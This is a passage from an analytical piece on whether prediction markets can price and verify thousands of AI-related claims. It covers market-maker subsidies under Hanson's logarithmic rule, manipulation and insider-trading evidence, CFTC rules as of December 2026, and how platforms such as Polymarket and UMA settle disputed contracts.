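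Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found evidence for the second effect in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed traders moved prices more in markets about a single person or company than in markets about broad quantities such as inflation or a stock index. In one example, students traded on a remark by Jeff Bezos's stepson about the family's plans for the Super Bowl, and the price of Bezos attending fell from about 70 cents to 30. Makers lose money to traders like these, but they still made 1.91 cents per contract on single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents on broad ones. Other takers overpaid for "yes" so consistently that their losses more than covered what the informed traders won.

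A market on an AI company's next release could probably attract people who bet for entertainment. But few of them would bet on signature cures, so an election lawyer would have little money to win there.

The group that corrects prices is also small. Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung studied Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025 in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026). Summarising the result in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram reports that about 3% of accounts earned persistent profits and generated most of the price discovery, the movement of prices towards what turned out to be true. The other accounts supplied most of the volume but didn't make prices more accurate.

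To separate skill from luck, the study compared each account's results with 10,000 simulations in which the direction of its trades was random. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the accounts with the largest profits beat this benchmark. Of the accounts that the study classed as skilled on one set of events, 44% were still skilled on another. That is good evidence that skill exists, but it also suggests that the 3% includes some lucky accounts. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that monthly performance on Polymarket was modestly persistent, but cautioned that this might reflect which traders stayed in the sample.

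Digital Today reports that 3.14% of 1.72 million accounts, trading across 210,322 markets, were skilled. That is about 54,000 skilled accounts, or about one for every four markets. If each followed 20 markets and they spread out evenly, every market would have about five skilled accounts. With ten times as many questions and no new traders, the average would fall to about one for every two markets.

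Traders wouldn't spread out evenly across the new questions, because they go where others are losing money. Most of the questions would probably attract no traders unless research became much cheaper, as AI forecasters might make it. Opening markets is easier. Bartlett and O'Hara count more than seven million on Kalshi, 87% of which are combined bets that a program generated.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that markets with wider spreads had smaller forecast errors, which seems to contradict this pessimism, but those markets may have had easier questions. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), which examined 600 Polymarket markets, found wider spreads on long shots, and long shots get good Brier scores simply because most of them fail. *Polymarket-v1 Database* suggests instead that niche markets attract informed specialists while casual bettors stay away, which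 is surely true of some niches.

### A sponsor who agrees to lose

Hanson describes an extreme case of a thin market, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody sensible will bet against her, so the price in an ordinary market cannot reflect what she knows. He proposes that a sponsor pay for a program that will always take the other side of her bets.

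The program is based on a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. In Hanson's version, anyone can replace the current forecast at any time if they agree to pay the previous forecaster what she is owed. The sponsor therefore pays only the last forecaster, however many people took part. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) recommends basing the payment on the logarithm of the probability.

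To a trader, this looks like an ordinary market maker. For a yes/no question, let y and n be the number of Yes and No contracts it has sold. It keeps a running total

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises C. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a sum that the sponsor chooses. The price of a Yes contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

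Before any sales, the price is 50 cents and C is b × ln 2. With a larger b, traders must buy more contracts to move the price by the same amount, so b sets the market's liquidity.

The sponsor can lose no more than b ln 2, or about 0.69b. By settlement, the program has collected C − b ln 2, and it owes y dollars if the answer is yes or n dollars if it is no. C is always larger than both y and n, so the payout can't exceed the amount collected by more than b ln 2. The loss gets close to that limit only if traders push the price almost all the way to the correct answer.

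The same formulas give the trader's profit. Taking the logarithm of the price gives b ln p = y − C. A trader who buys Yes contracts raises y by the number she buys and C by the amount she pays. If the answer is yes, her profit is the first minus the second, so moving the price from p to r earns her b ln(r/p). If the answer is no, she gets b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)), which is a loss. When r is the true probability, her average profit is

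b × [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the old price was right, and for small errors it grows roughly with the square of the error. A trader maximises her expected profit by moving the price to what she believes, because beyond that point she would be paying more for each contract than she thinks it is worth.

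The sponsor can work backwards from the cost of research. Suppose again that the research costs $50, and that the price starts at 50%.

| | Research moves the price to 70% | Research moves the price to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.0823 | 0.0050 |
| b that gives an expected profit of $50 | $608 | $9,980 |
| Contracts the trader buys | 515 | 2,003 |
| What she pays for them | $310 | $1,052 |
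| Her profit if the answer is yes | $204 | $952 |
| Sponsor's worst-case loss | $421 | $6,900 |

The correction in the second column is a quarter of the size but needs about 16 times the liquidity, so small improvements are expensive to support. The sponsor doesn't need to know in advance which way the price should move, because research that pointed to 30% would pay the same as research that pointed to 70%.

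These figures are minimums. They leave out fees and risk, although the trader in the first column stands to lose $310 for an expected gain of $50. They are also based on only one person doing the research. If two people do it, whoever trades second finds the price already corrected and earns nothing. A trader who expects to be first only half the time needs twice the b.

### The bill for 10,000 questions

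The sponsor should expect to lose what the trader expects to win. *LOPMM* (2026) states that if the closing prices are right, the sponsor's average loss is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the closing and opening prices. In both columns of the table, that is $50 per question, or $500,000 for 10,000 questions. To cover the worst case on all 10,000 questions, the sponsor would need a reserve of $4.2 million for the larger corrections and $69 million for the smaller ones.

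If the questions are unrelated, a sponsor could safely hold much less money, because gains on some would offset losses on others. For example, the sponsor keeps the trader's $310 when the price closes at 70% and the answer is no. Over 10,000 independent questions that all behave as in the table, the total loss would be very unlikely to exceed about $570,000 in the first case or $800,000 in the second, since those results are three standard deviations from the average. But questions about chatbots are often related. A single change in how a company trains its model could make hundreds of answers wrong at once, so the sponsor would need to hold more money.

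This saving also disappears if the answer leaks while people can still trade. Suppose the researcher has moved a price from 50% to 70%, and the result then appears on a public website. The first person to notice can push the price to 100% or 0% without risk. On average, that person takes $371 from the sponsor, more than seven times what the researcher earned. Over 10,000 questions, leaks would cost $3.7 million in the first case and nearly $69 million in the second.

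Trading must therefore close before the answer comes out. This is easy for an official statistic with a publication date, but hard for the invented contract on a coding benchmark, because a qualifying score could appear on the leaderboard any day. The sponsor could instead ask what one scheduled test will show and close the market the day before, but the price would stop responding to news once trading closed.

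### When the answer is already available

Checking a chatbot's claim is different, because the sponsor wants someone to look up the answer and push the price all the way to 0% or 100%. As Hanson advises, the sponsor should open the market at its own best estimate. At the 12% error rate for chatbot answers on voting, a claim has an 88% chance of being true before anyone checks it. If the sponsor opens the market at 50% instead, a first trader who knows only this average can move the price to 88% and can expect to collect 47% of all the money the sponsor will pay out.

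Opening the market at 88% pays the traders who check the claims. To repay $50 of research per claim, b must be about $136. A trader who finds that a claim is true moves the price from 88% to almost 100% and earns $17. If she finds that it is false, she earns $289. She averages $50 per claim over many claims, and most of that comes from finding errors, which is what a sponsor would want to pay for.

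But paying someone $50 to look up each answer would cost the same. The market saves money only if it attracts people who already know the answers or can find them for less. Cutting b to a tenth, or $13.60, would reduce the cost of 10,000 claims to about $50,000 on average. An Arizona election official who already knew the law would still earn $29 for correcting the false deadline, but only if she noticed the market, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

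There is good evidence that automated market makers help. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that they did better than order books in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The market makers used Hanson's logarithmic rule. The forecasters had already joined an experiment, though, so the result doesn't show how large a sponsor must make the liquidity parameter b to attract a stranger to a dull question.

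### Paying people to post offers

The large platforms subsidise liquidity differently, by rewarding traders who post offers. Bartlett and O'Hara describe two such programmes at Kalshi. In one, selected firms promise to keep offers to buy and sell in the book, in return for lower fees and adjusted position limits. The other pays ordinary members for posting offers that improve the book, from a small fixed daily pool, on markets that Kalshi picks. Bartlett and O'Hara call these payments negligible compared with what makers earn from over-optimistic takers. *The Conversation Turns First* (2026) reports that taker fees in some Polymarket markets partly fund rebates to makers. Rebates funded by trading fees do little for a market where nobody trades.

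*Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported in June 2026 that most market-making firms were holding off on prediction markets because of patchy liquidity and legal issues. Kalshi has said that large institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids, and that more than 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals, supply the rest.

Market makers also receive these payments for posting offers, whatever they know about the question. A program could collect them by offering to buy every chatbot answer at 87 cents and sell it at 89, without checking any state's law. It would still be useful if it gave the election lawyer someone to trade with. But she would sell to it only when the answer was false, and it would withdraw if its losses to people like her exceeded the payments. To keep it trading, the platform would have to cover those losses, as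 the sponsor of Hanson's market maker agrees to do from the start.

Nobody seems to have measured how the programmes affect accuracy on thinly traded questions. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) argues that researchers should study firms' obligations, incentive payments and automated trading separately, because each may work differently. Dalen also expects forecasts to improve less than trading conditions do. His tests use simulated markets, so they can't confirm either idea.

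### Letting one trade update many prices

Another remedy is to let each trade update the prices of several related questions. In an ordinary exchange, every contract has its own price, so new information about one question changes the price of another only if somebody trades on both. An exchange can instead use Hanson's rule to run a single market over all combinations of answers.

Suppose a chatbot has made two claims about Arizona's voting rules, and traders give each an 88% chance of being true. If the first is false, the model has probably learned from an outdated version of the law, so traders put the chance that the second is true at 60% in that case. When the lawyer shows that the first claim is false, the price of the second drops from 88% to 60% without another trade. If she finds that the first is true, the price of the second rises to about 92%. Under the logarithmic rule, a bet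 on the second claim, given that the first is false, leaves the price of the first unchanged, so someone who understands the connection can bet on it without an opinion on whether the first claim is true.

Hanson proves that the combined market costs the sponsor no more than separate markets with the same b. In this example, if traders eventually learn both answers, the combined market would pay out $95 on average, compared with $100 for two separate markets with b at $136. The $5 saving comes out of the second researcher's pay. The first discovery has already revealed part of the second answer, so checking the second claim earns about $45 on average, which no longer covers $50 of work. Linking the questions immediately improves the second claim's price, but it also makes a full check of that claim a little less likely.

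Someone also has to estimate the links, such as the second claim's 60% chance, and a bad estimate would spread one trader's discovery to the wrong prices. Links also help little with isolated facts. Traders can learn something about other outdated rules from an error about Arizona's deadline, but almost nothing about whether the same chatbot has the right address for a polling place in Ohio.

Computing the prices also gets harder as questions are added. Hanson, in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, calls the task easy for up to millions of numbers, but 20 yes/no questions already have more than a million combinations of answers. For thousands of questions, designers must assume that most are related only through a few others, a structure statisticians call a Bayesian network.

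IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded two projects, DAGGRE and SciCast, that tried to make this work with real forecasters. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (posted in 2016), compares the two in slides written before SciCast opened. DAGGRE covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims open at a time and 300 users a month. It paid users $3,000 a month regardless of how well they forecast, or about $10 each if that was the total. SciCast was to cover science and technology from around November 2013, with about 1,000 claims, 3,000 users a month and no pay.

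These numbers don't measure whether the links made forecasts more accurate. Hanson says laboratory experiments confirmed their accuracy, but the people in those experiments had already agreed to take part. DAGGRE had about three monthly users for every open claim. SciCast aimed for the same ratio with ten times as many claims, so its plan didn't rely on each user covering more of them. At that rate, 10,000 questions would need about 30,000 users a month.

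## How easily can an interested party move a thin price?

A market with few traders is cheap to move. Suppose the sponsor opens markets on 10,000 chatbot answers at 88 cents each, with Hanson's liquidity parameter b at only $13.60. To make its answers look 97% reliable, the company behind the chatbot could lift each price from 88 to 97 cents for about $19 under Hanson's formula. It would gain $1.32 if the answer is true and lose the $19 if it is false. With 12% of answers false, the average loss is $1.10 per answer, so turning all 10,000 from pink to plain text in Hanson's colour scheme would cost the company about $11,000.

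A manipulator, like this company, pays to shift a price. An insider trades on private knowledge, such as an unreleased model's test scores, and usually moves the price towards the truth. An outcome-setter can decide the answer, as a company can when a contract depends on its own release date. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) also treats manipulation, insider trading and "corruption-prone" contracts as separate problems.

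A thin market makes prices easier for the manipulator to move, but it makes it harder for the other two to make money, because they need somebody to take the other side of a large bet and in a thin market nobody will.

### Two-dollar bets that lasted two months

The best evidence on manipulation comes from an experiment in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). The experiment used Manifold, where people bet a play currency that they could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until each price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until each price fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. No bet cost more than $2. Artificial intelligence was the largest topic, with 103 markets.

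Rasooly and Rozzi chose the direction of their bets at random, so the bets contained no information, and well-informed traders should have reversed their effect on prices. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more at 60 days. They then measured the gap between the average price in markets they had pushed up and the average in markets they had pushed down, adjusting for each market's starting price.

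| Time since the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points, so some effect clearly remained. Among the 771 markets that had not settled by then, the gap was 5.9 points. After one week, about 4.4 points of the 5-point upward pushes remained, compared with about 3.1 points of the downward pushes. A company trying to look good would benefit if upward pushes last longer, but the difference could be chance.

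Earlier research had suggested that manipulation fades quickly. A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that it had little visible effect after a short transition. In an experiment at racetracks, Camerer placed large bets on random horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But racetrack bettors had plenty of other information about the horses and had to act before the race. In another experiment, Rhode and Strumpf placed only 15 bets on two related election markets, too few to detect small lasting effects.

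In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push can last because the traders who bet against the new price each have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop before the price is all the way back. In simulations where traders ignored the market price when forming their beliefs, 11 traders undid 40% of a push and 61 traders undid 82%. When the 11 traders instead gave 80% of the weight to the market price and 20% to their own opinion, they undid only 16%. Someone with no other source of information on a niche question may well give the price that much weight.

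The experiment partly supports this explanation. The next table shows how much of the original 10-point gap remained after a week in different kinds of market. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the characteristic had no effect.

| Characteristic | Gap where high or present | Gap where low or absent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.04 |
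| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.07 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.10 |
| Total volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.19 |

All five differences go in the expected direction, but only recent trading passes the usual 5% threshold, and one of five tests might pass by luck. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these characteristics at random. Still, recent trading plausibly matters more than total volume, because a trader who left months ago won't correct the price. Having more traders helped only somewhat. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, 37% of the push disappeared in a week.

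Real money doesn't appear to have made much difference to how traders responded. In a follow-up from December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices up or down by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. The 8-point gap between the two groups fell to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days, so traders had undone 42% of the push. That is faster than in the main experiment, but the estimate is imprecise, and these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders undid 43% of the push with redeemable currency and 51% with play money.

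Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the problem, since a real manipulator could bet repeatedly, vary the amounts and post misleading comments. Their main experiment also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, and most markets on chatbot answers would probably be that small. But they pushed prices by small amounts, and traders might find a sudden jump of 30 points suspicious and reverse it.

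A 5-point push does little harm to average accuracy, adding only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score if the original price was right. It matters more when readers rely on thresholds, as with Hanson's colours, where moving an error price from 7% to 2% removes the warning. The experiment provides little evidence about prices this low, because lowering them further usually cost more than the $2 limit.

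Large platforms have many small markets too. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the average volume of a Polymarket market was $108,866, but the median was $5,817.

### Free money, if anyone notices

Manipulators usually lose money, and other traders can win it. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Oprea argue that manipulation can therefore make prices more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that other traders know only roughly. Those traders allow for the push they expect, so on average it has no effect on the price. The part they can't predict makes informed trading more profitable, which leads traders to do more research.

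In the chatbot example, the company loses an average of $1.10 per answer, which raises the expected earnings of someone who checks that answer and trades on the result by the same amount, from about $5 to $6.10. If checking costs $50, it still isn't worth doing, and the false price stands. With b at $136, the same push would cost the company $11 on average and raise the checker's expected earnings from $50 to $61, so checking would make a profit instead of breaking even.

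Hanson and Oprea's argument assumes that traders are watching for manipulation and can profit by correcting it, so it doesn't apply to a market nobody watches. Rasooly and Rozzi's bets created the kind of profit opportunities the theory describes, but very small ones. Near a price of 50%, a trader who fully reversed the effect of a $2 bet could expect to earn about ten cents. Manifold has many automated traders that look for such mistakes, yet three quarters of the average price change remained a week later.

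A sponsor could apply the theory by raising b, so that manipulators lose more and whoever corrects them earns more. But the sponsor would have to pay for the higher b on every question, including those nobody tries to manipulate.

Readers may distrust prices even if nobody has manipulated them. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2022), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran a laboratory experiment in which people acting as managers could use market prices to choose a policy. The managers underused the information in the prices when the market contained manipulators. Suspicion alone had a similar effect, and led to worse choices even when there was no manipulation.

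A laboratory experiment can't show how much voters or AI customers would distrust a real market. But the result suggests that a company embarrassed by a market price could discredit that price without trading, by alleging that a competitor had moved it. The allegation would be hard to disprove in a market where $19 moves the price by nine cents. Publishing the cost of moving each price would help readers judge such allegations, but it would also show manipulators which prices are cheapest to move.

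### Employees who already know

OpenAI has already dismissed an employee for insider trading on prediction markets. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo announced the dismissal to staff in 2026 and wrote that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report by Wired. OpenAI revealed neither the person's name nor the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades made any price more accurate.

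There may have been other cases. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data platform Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The platform looked at signs such as an account's age, its trading history and the size of its bet, but an excited outsider opening a first account could show some of the same signs.

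The largest case at an AI company concerned search trends. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the alias "AlphaRaccoon", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* reports that he allegedly used confidential data from Google's "Year in Search". It adds that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of US prediction exchanges, brought a civil case the same day. In September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

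Insiders can move prices a long way with little money. The study that credited about 3% of Polymarket accounts with most price discovery also flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and became inactive after it. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* that these suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders. Some of that difference could be because the suspected insiders traded in thinner markets, where each dollar moves the price further.

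The suspected insiders' trades were concentrated in too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. The study had fewer than one such account for every hundred markets. Even if all these accounts had inside knowledge, their trades would not have made most niche markets more accurate.

A broader search found many more suspicious trades. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes a screen that flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in abnormal profit. But profitability was one of the screen's five signals, so the high win rate partly reflects how the traders were selected. The screen also excluded positions below $500, and on many niche questions nobody could place a bet that large at a sensible price.

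### Is the accuracy worth the harm?

Suppose a company publicly claims that its new model passes a certain safety test, and an engineer who has seen it fail sells contracts on that claim until the price drops to 10 cents. The public gets a warning it might not otherwise have had. But the engineer also takes money from traders who couldn't have known about the failure, breaks a duty to an employer, and stands to profit if the model fails.

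These losses could eventually make prices worse. In *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, Dubach argues that market makers who fear insiders will widen their spreads, driving other traders away, and that the lost liquidity will offset the gain in accuracy. Bartlett and O'Hara found that spreads on Kalshi were only modestly wider in markets about a single person or company, even though informed trades moved those prices more. That is evidence against a collapse in liquidity in popular markets, where over-optimistic bettors cover the market makers' losses. A contract on one model's safety test would have few such bettors, so Dubach's argument is more worrying there.

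*Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) describes research suggesting that people and bots can use Polymarket's public ledger to copy suspected insiders. Copying would bring inside information into the price faster, but it could also help a manipulator, who could open a new account, place one large bet and hope that others mistake it for an insider's.

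The public seems to gain little from insiders' bets on most claims about AI. If a release date leaks this way, people learn it a few days before the company would have announced it. Safety claims are more important, but in a thin market an engineer might risk being fired and prosecuted for less than $100. Anyone willing to take that risk to warn the public would have better ways to do it than placing a bet that few people see.

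Insider trading is hardly a problem for most claims by AI. The answer to the Arizona question is in a public law, so an election lawyer who trades on it isn't using anyone's secret. A sponsor could therefore exclude an AI company's employees from markets about the company's unreleased products and still let experts trade on factual errors. Kalshi has added employment checks on selected markets, according to Chepkova, but such checks won't stop someone from passing a tip to a friend. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, says in *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* that money trails often end at a company holding funds for thousands of customers, and it argues for banning the types of market most exposed to insiders.

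### Traders who decide the answer

Someone who controls an outcome can profit from betting on it without having to predict anything. Suppose "yes" trades at 40 cents on whether a company will release a model by June 30, and the model is ready on June 28. Managers could buy "no" at 60 cents and delay the release until July 1. In a market that turns over 1,880 contracts, a rough figure for a typical Kalshi market, they would make at most $752. No large AI company would delay a product for that. But a junior employee who controls something smaller, such as the day a benchmark score goes online, might be tempted.

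Traders have more reason to manipulate an outcome when more money is bet on it and when changing it costs less. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts attract heavy betting, and traders can affect their outcome. Each contract pays according to whether bitcoin's price is higher at the end of the five minutes than at the start. In a working paper reported by Unchained, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and others suggest that a small group may have made $8.2 million by moving the price on the Binance exchange just before settlement.

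*Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds* reports on periods when the market gave one side at least a 90% chance just before the close. If a late push on Binance went against that side, the outcome reversed 34% of the time, compared with 1% without a push. Late news could explain some of those reversals, since it would also cause a burst of trading. But the most suspicious activity came overnight and at weekends, when trading volumes were lower and bitcoin's price was easier to move, which fits manipulation better than news.

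Contracts on AI need an outcome that costs more to change than a trader could win by changing it. A state election law easily meets this requirement. A leaderboard score is a weaker choice because a company can tune a model to the leaderboard, and a release date is weaker still because the company chooses it.

A sponsor might want people to change the outcome. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the chatbot gives the correct Arizona deadline on October 1, and it trades at 10 cents because the chatbot still gets it wrong. The company could buy contracts, fix the error and collect. Traders who bet against the fix would lose, but voters would get the right date. The sponsor would have to watch for someone at the company betting on the error and leaving it in place.

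### US rules in December 2026

US law puts the main burden of preventing manipulation on exchanges. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains that exchanges regulated by the CFTC must follow "Core Principles". Principle 3 lets them list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Principle 4 requires them to have the capacity to prevent manipulation and price distortion through surveillance and enforcement, and Principle 12 requires rules against abusive practices.

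In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory after an exchange closed two insider trading cases against its own members, according to Mayer Brown (2026). In March, CFTC staff warned that some categories of contract might carry a heightened risk of manipulation, InGame reported. The agency then proposed a rule that could have let it prohibit many contracts decided by individuals' actions. *Mention markets could be the gap in CFTC prediction rules* reported that experts thought the proposal left out one of the most vulnerable categories.

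In September, CFTC staff raised the standard that exchanges must meet to list contracts that settle on a named person's words or actions (Randall, 2026, *CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct*). Staff presume that such contracts are open to manipulation and require exchanges to make a "heightened showing" to list them (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*). The staff guidance covers how to meet existing principles and doesn't ban the contracts outright.

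On December 4 the CFTC approved a final rule on "public interest determinations" (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule covers contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts and takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). Ordinary contracts on AI releases and chatbot answers fall outside those categories, so Core Principle 3 remains the more relevant test for them. Another final rule may make suspicious trades easier to trace, because it requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

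A contract on whether a named AI executive will mention a model in a speech would clearly have to meet the higher standard. A contract on a company's release date is harder to classify because many people may share the decision, but an exchange would still have to show that nobody could easily manipulate it. The Arizona contract looks safer, since no trader can change the state's election law before the closing date. Traders could still easily move its price, though, and an exchange with 10,000 such contracts would have to watch all of them for price distortion, including those that earn it almost nothing in fees.

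## Who decides what is true across thousands of questions?

An exchange that listed 10,000 contracts on AI claims would also have to settle each one. How hard that is depends on what it takes to check the claim.

| What it takes to check the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Running a program, at almost no cost | This computer-readable proof of a theorem is valid |
| Waiting for a dated public event | The company will release its new model by June 30 |
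| Paying for expert work | Arizona voters have five business days to cure a signature |
| Nothing would settle it | This model is more trustworthy than that one |

A market adds little when a program can do the checking. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer can then verify every step. Anyone who doubts the proof can run the program, so a sponsor who opened a market would just be paying traders to run it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one. Markets are much better suited to dated events, because anyone can look up the answer, but only after the event.

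Most AI claims take some expert work to check. A lawyer can check the Arizona deadline in ten minutes, while a team might need weeks to test a model for a safety property. A market price is most valuable for claims like these, since it could stand in for a check that nobody has paid for. But traders only have a reason to care about the truth if they expect somebody to pay for the check at least some of the time.

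A contract that never settles never pays out. Someone who buys it at 40 cents profits only if somebody else later pays more, so the price depends on what traders expect other traders to pay. An exchange can make such a contract settle by naming a judge or a test to decide it. The claim "more trustworthy" might become "gives fewer wrong answers to these 500 questions", which somebody can check but which is much narrower.

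### How the platforms settle now

Every contract comes with written rules, which usually name a deadline and a source. Platforms differ in who applies them. For asset prices, a program can read a data feed without any interpretation. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that Kalshi's staff check outcomes against the named sources and a committee takes the ambiguous cases. Staff can handle almost any question, but each market takes some of their time, and traders have to trust the company.

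Polymarket relies mostly on outsiders to settle its questions through UMA, a blockchain protocol whose token holders vote on disputed answers. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if they are wrong. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, between two hours and two days, it stands. A challenger has to post an equal bond. On Polymarket, a first challenge can reset the question so that someone proposes an answer again, and a later one can send it to a vote of people who have staked UMA tokens. Votes count in proportion to the tokens staked, the process takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake. UMA also has a managed version that can restrict who may propose answers and set a different bond for each question, according to the security firm OpenZeppelin.

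Few answers reach a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed answers in Polymarket's blockchain records, or about 1%. UMA's own figure is 1.67% of more than 22,000 answers. At 1%, an exchange with 10,000 questions would have about 100 disputes, many of them routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

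A low dispute rate doesn't show that the unchallenged answers are right, especially in niche markets. Traders with thousands of dollars at stake will check a proposed answer carefully, but someone who holds 20 contracts has at most $20 to gain from correcting it and must put up $750 to dispute it. A wrong answer in a thin market could easily stand unless the chance of a reward attracts outsiders who look for bad proposals.

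### A $200 million argument about a suit

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between May 22 and June 30. Traders bet more than $200 million on it. Zelensky then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and the New York Post called the outfit a suit, according to a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Some traders disagreed because it lacked a tie or matching pieces (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

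People proposed both "yes" and "no", and others challenged both. The answer changed from "yes" to "no" over nine days of disputes, and a vote of UMA's token holders settled it as "no". Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* reports that the most a menswear expert could say for the ruling was that it was technically defensible. Angry traders complained that a few large token holders had too much control, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

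More evidence wouldn't have settled the dispute, because everyone had seen the same photographs and disagreed about what a word meant. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract got stuck on a similar question, whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Claims about AI often use words that can be disputed in the same way. A company might say it has "released" a model that only 50 testers can use, or call a model "open" while withholding its training data.

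Disputes also arise when an event happens before a contract's deadline but is disclosed after it. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* describes a contract on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, the company sold some before the deadline but disclosed it afterwards. Two proposals to resolve the contract as "no" were challenged, and traders sued Polymarket after the final ruling of "no". A contract on AI capabilities with a June 30 deadline could fail in the same way if a model reached the required score in June but its developer announced it in July.

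Naming one source in the rules prevents most of these arguments, but the source can be wrong or late. One contract on when a US government shutdown would end depended on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until the 13th, and a16z crypto notes that people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. Likewise, a benchmark contract that settles on a leaderboard and has a June 30 deadline would pay nothing for a qualifying score reached that day if the maintainers posted it on July 1.

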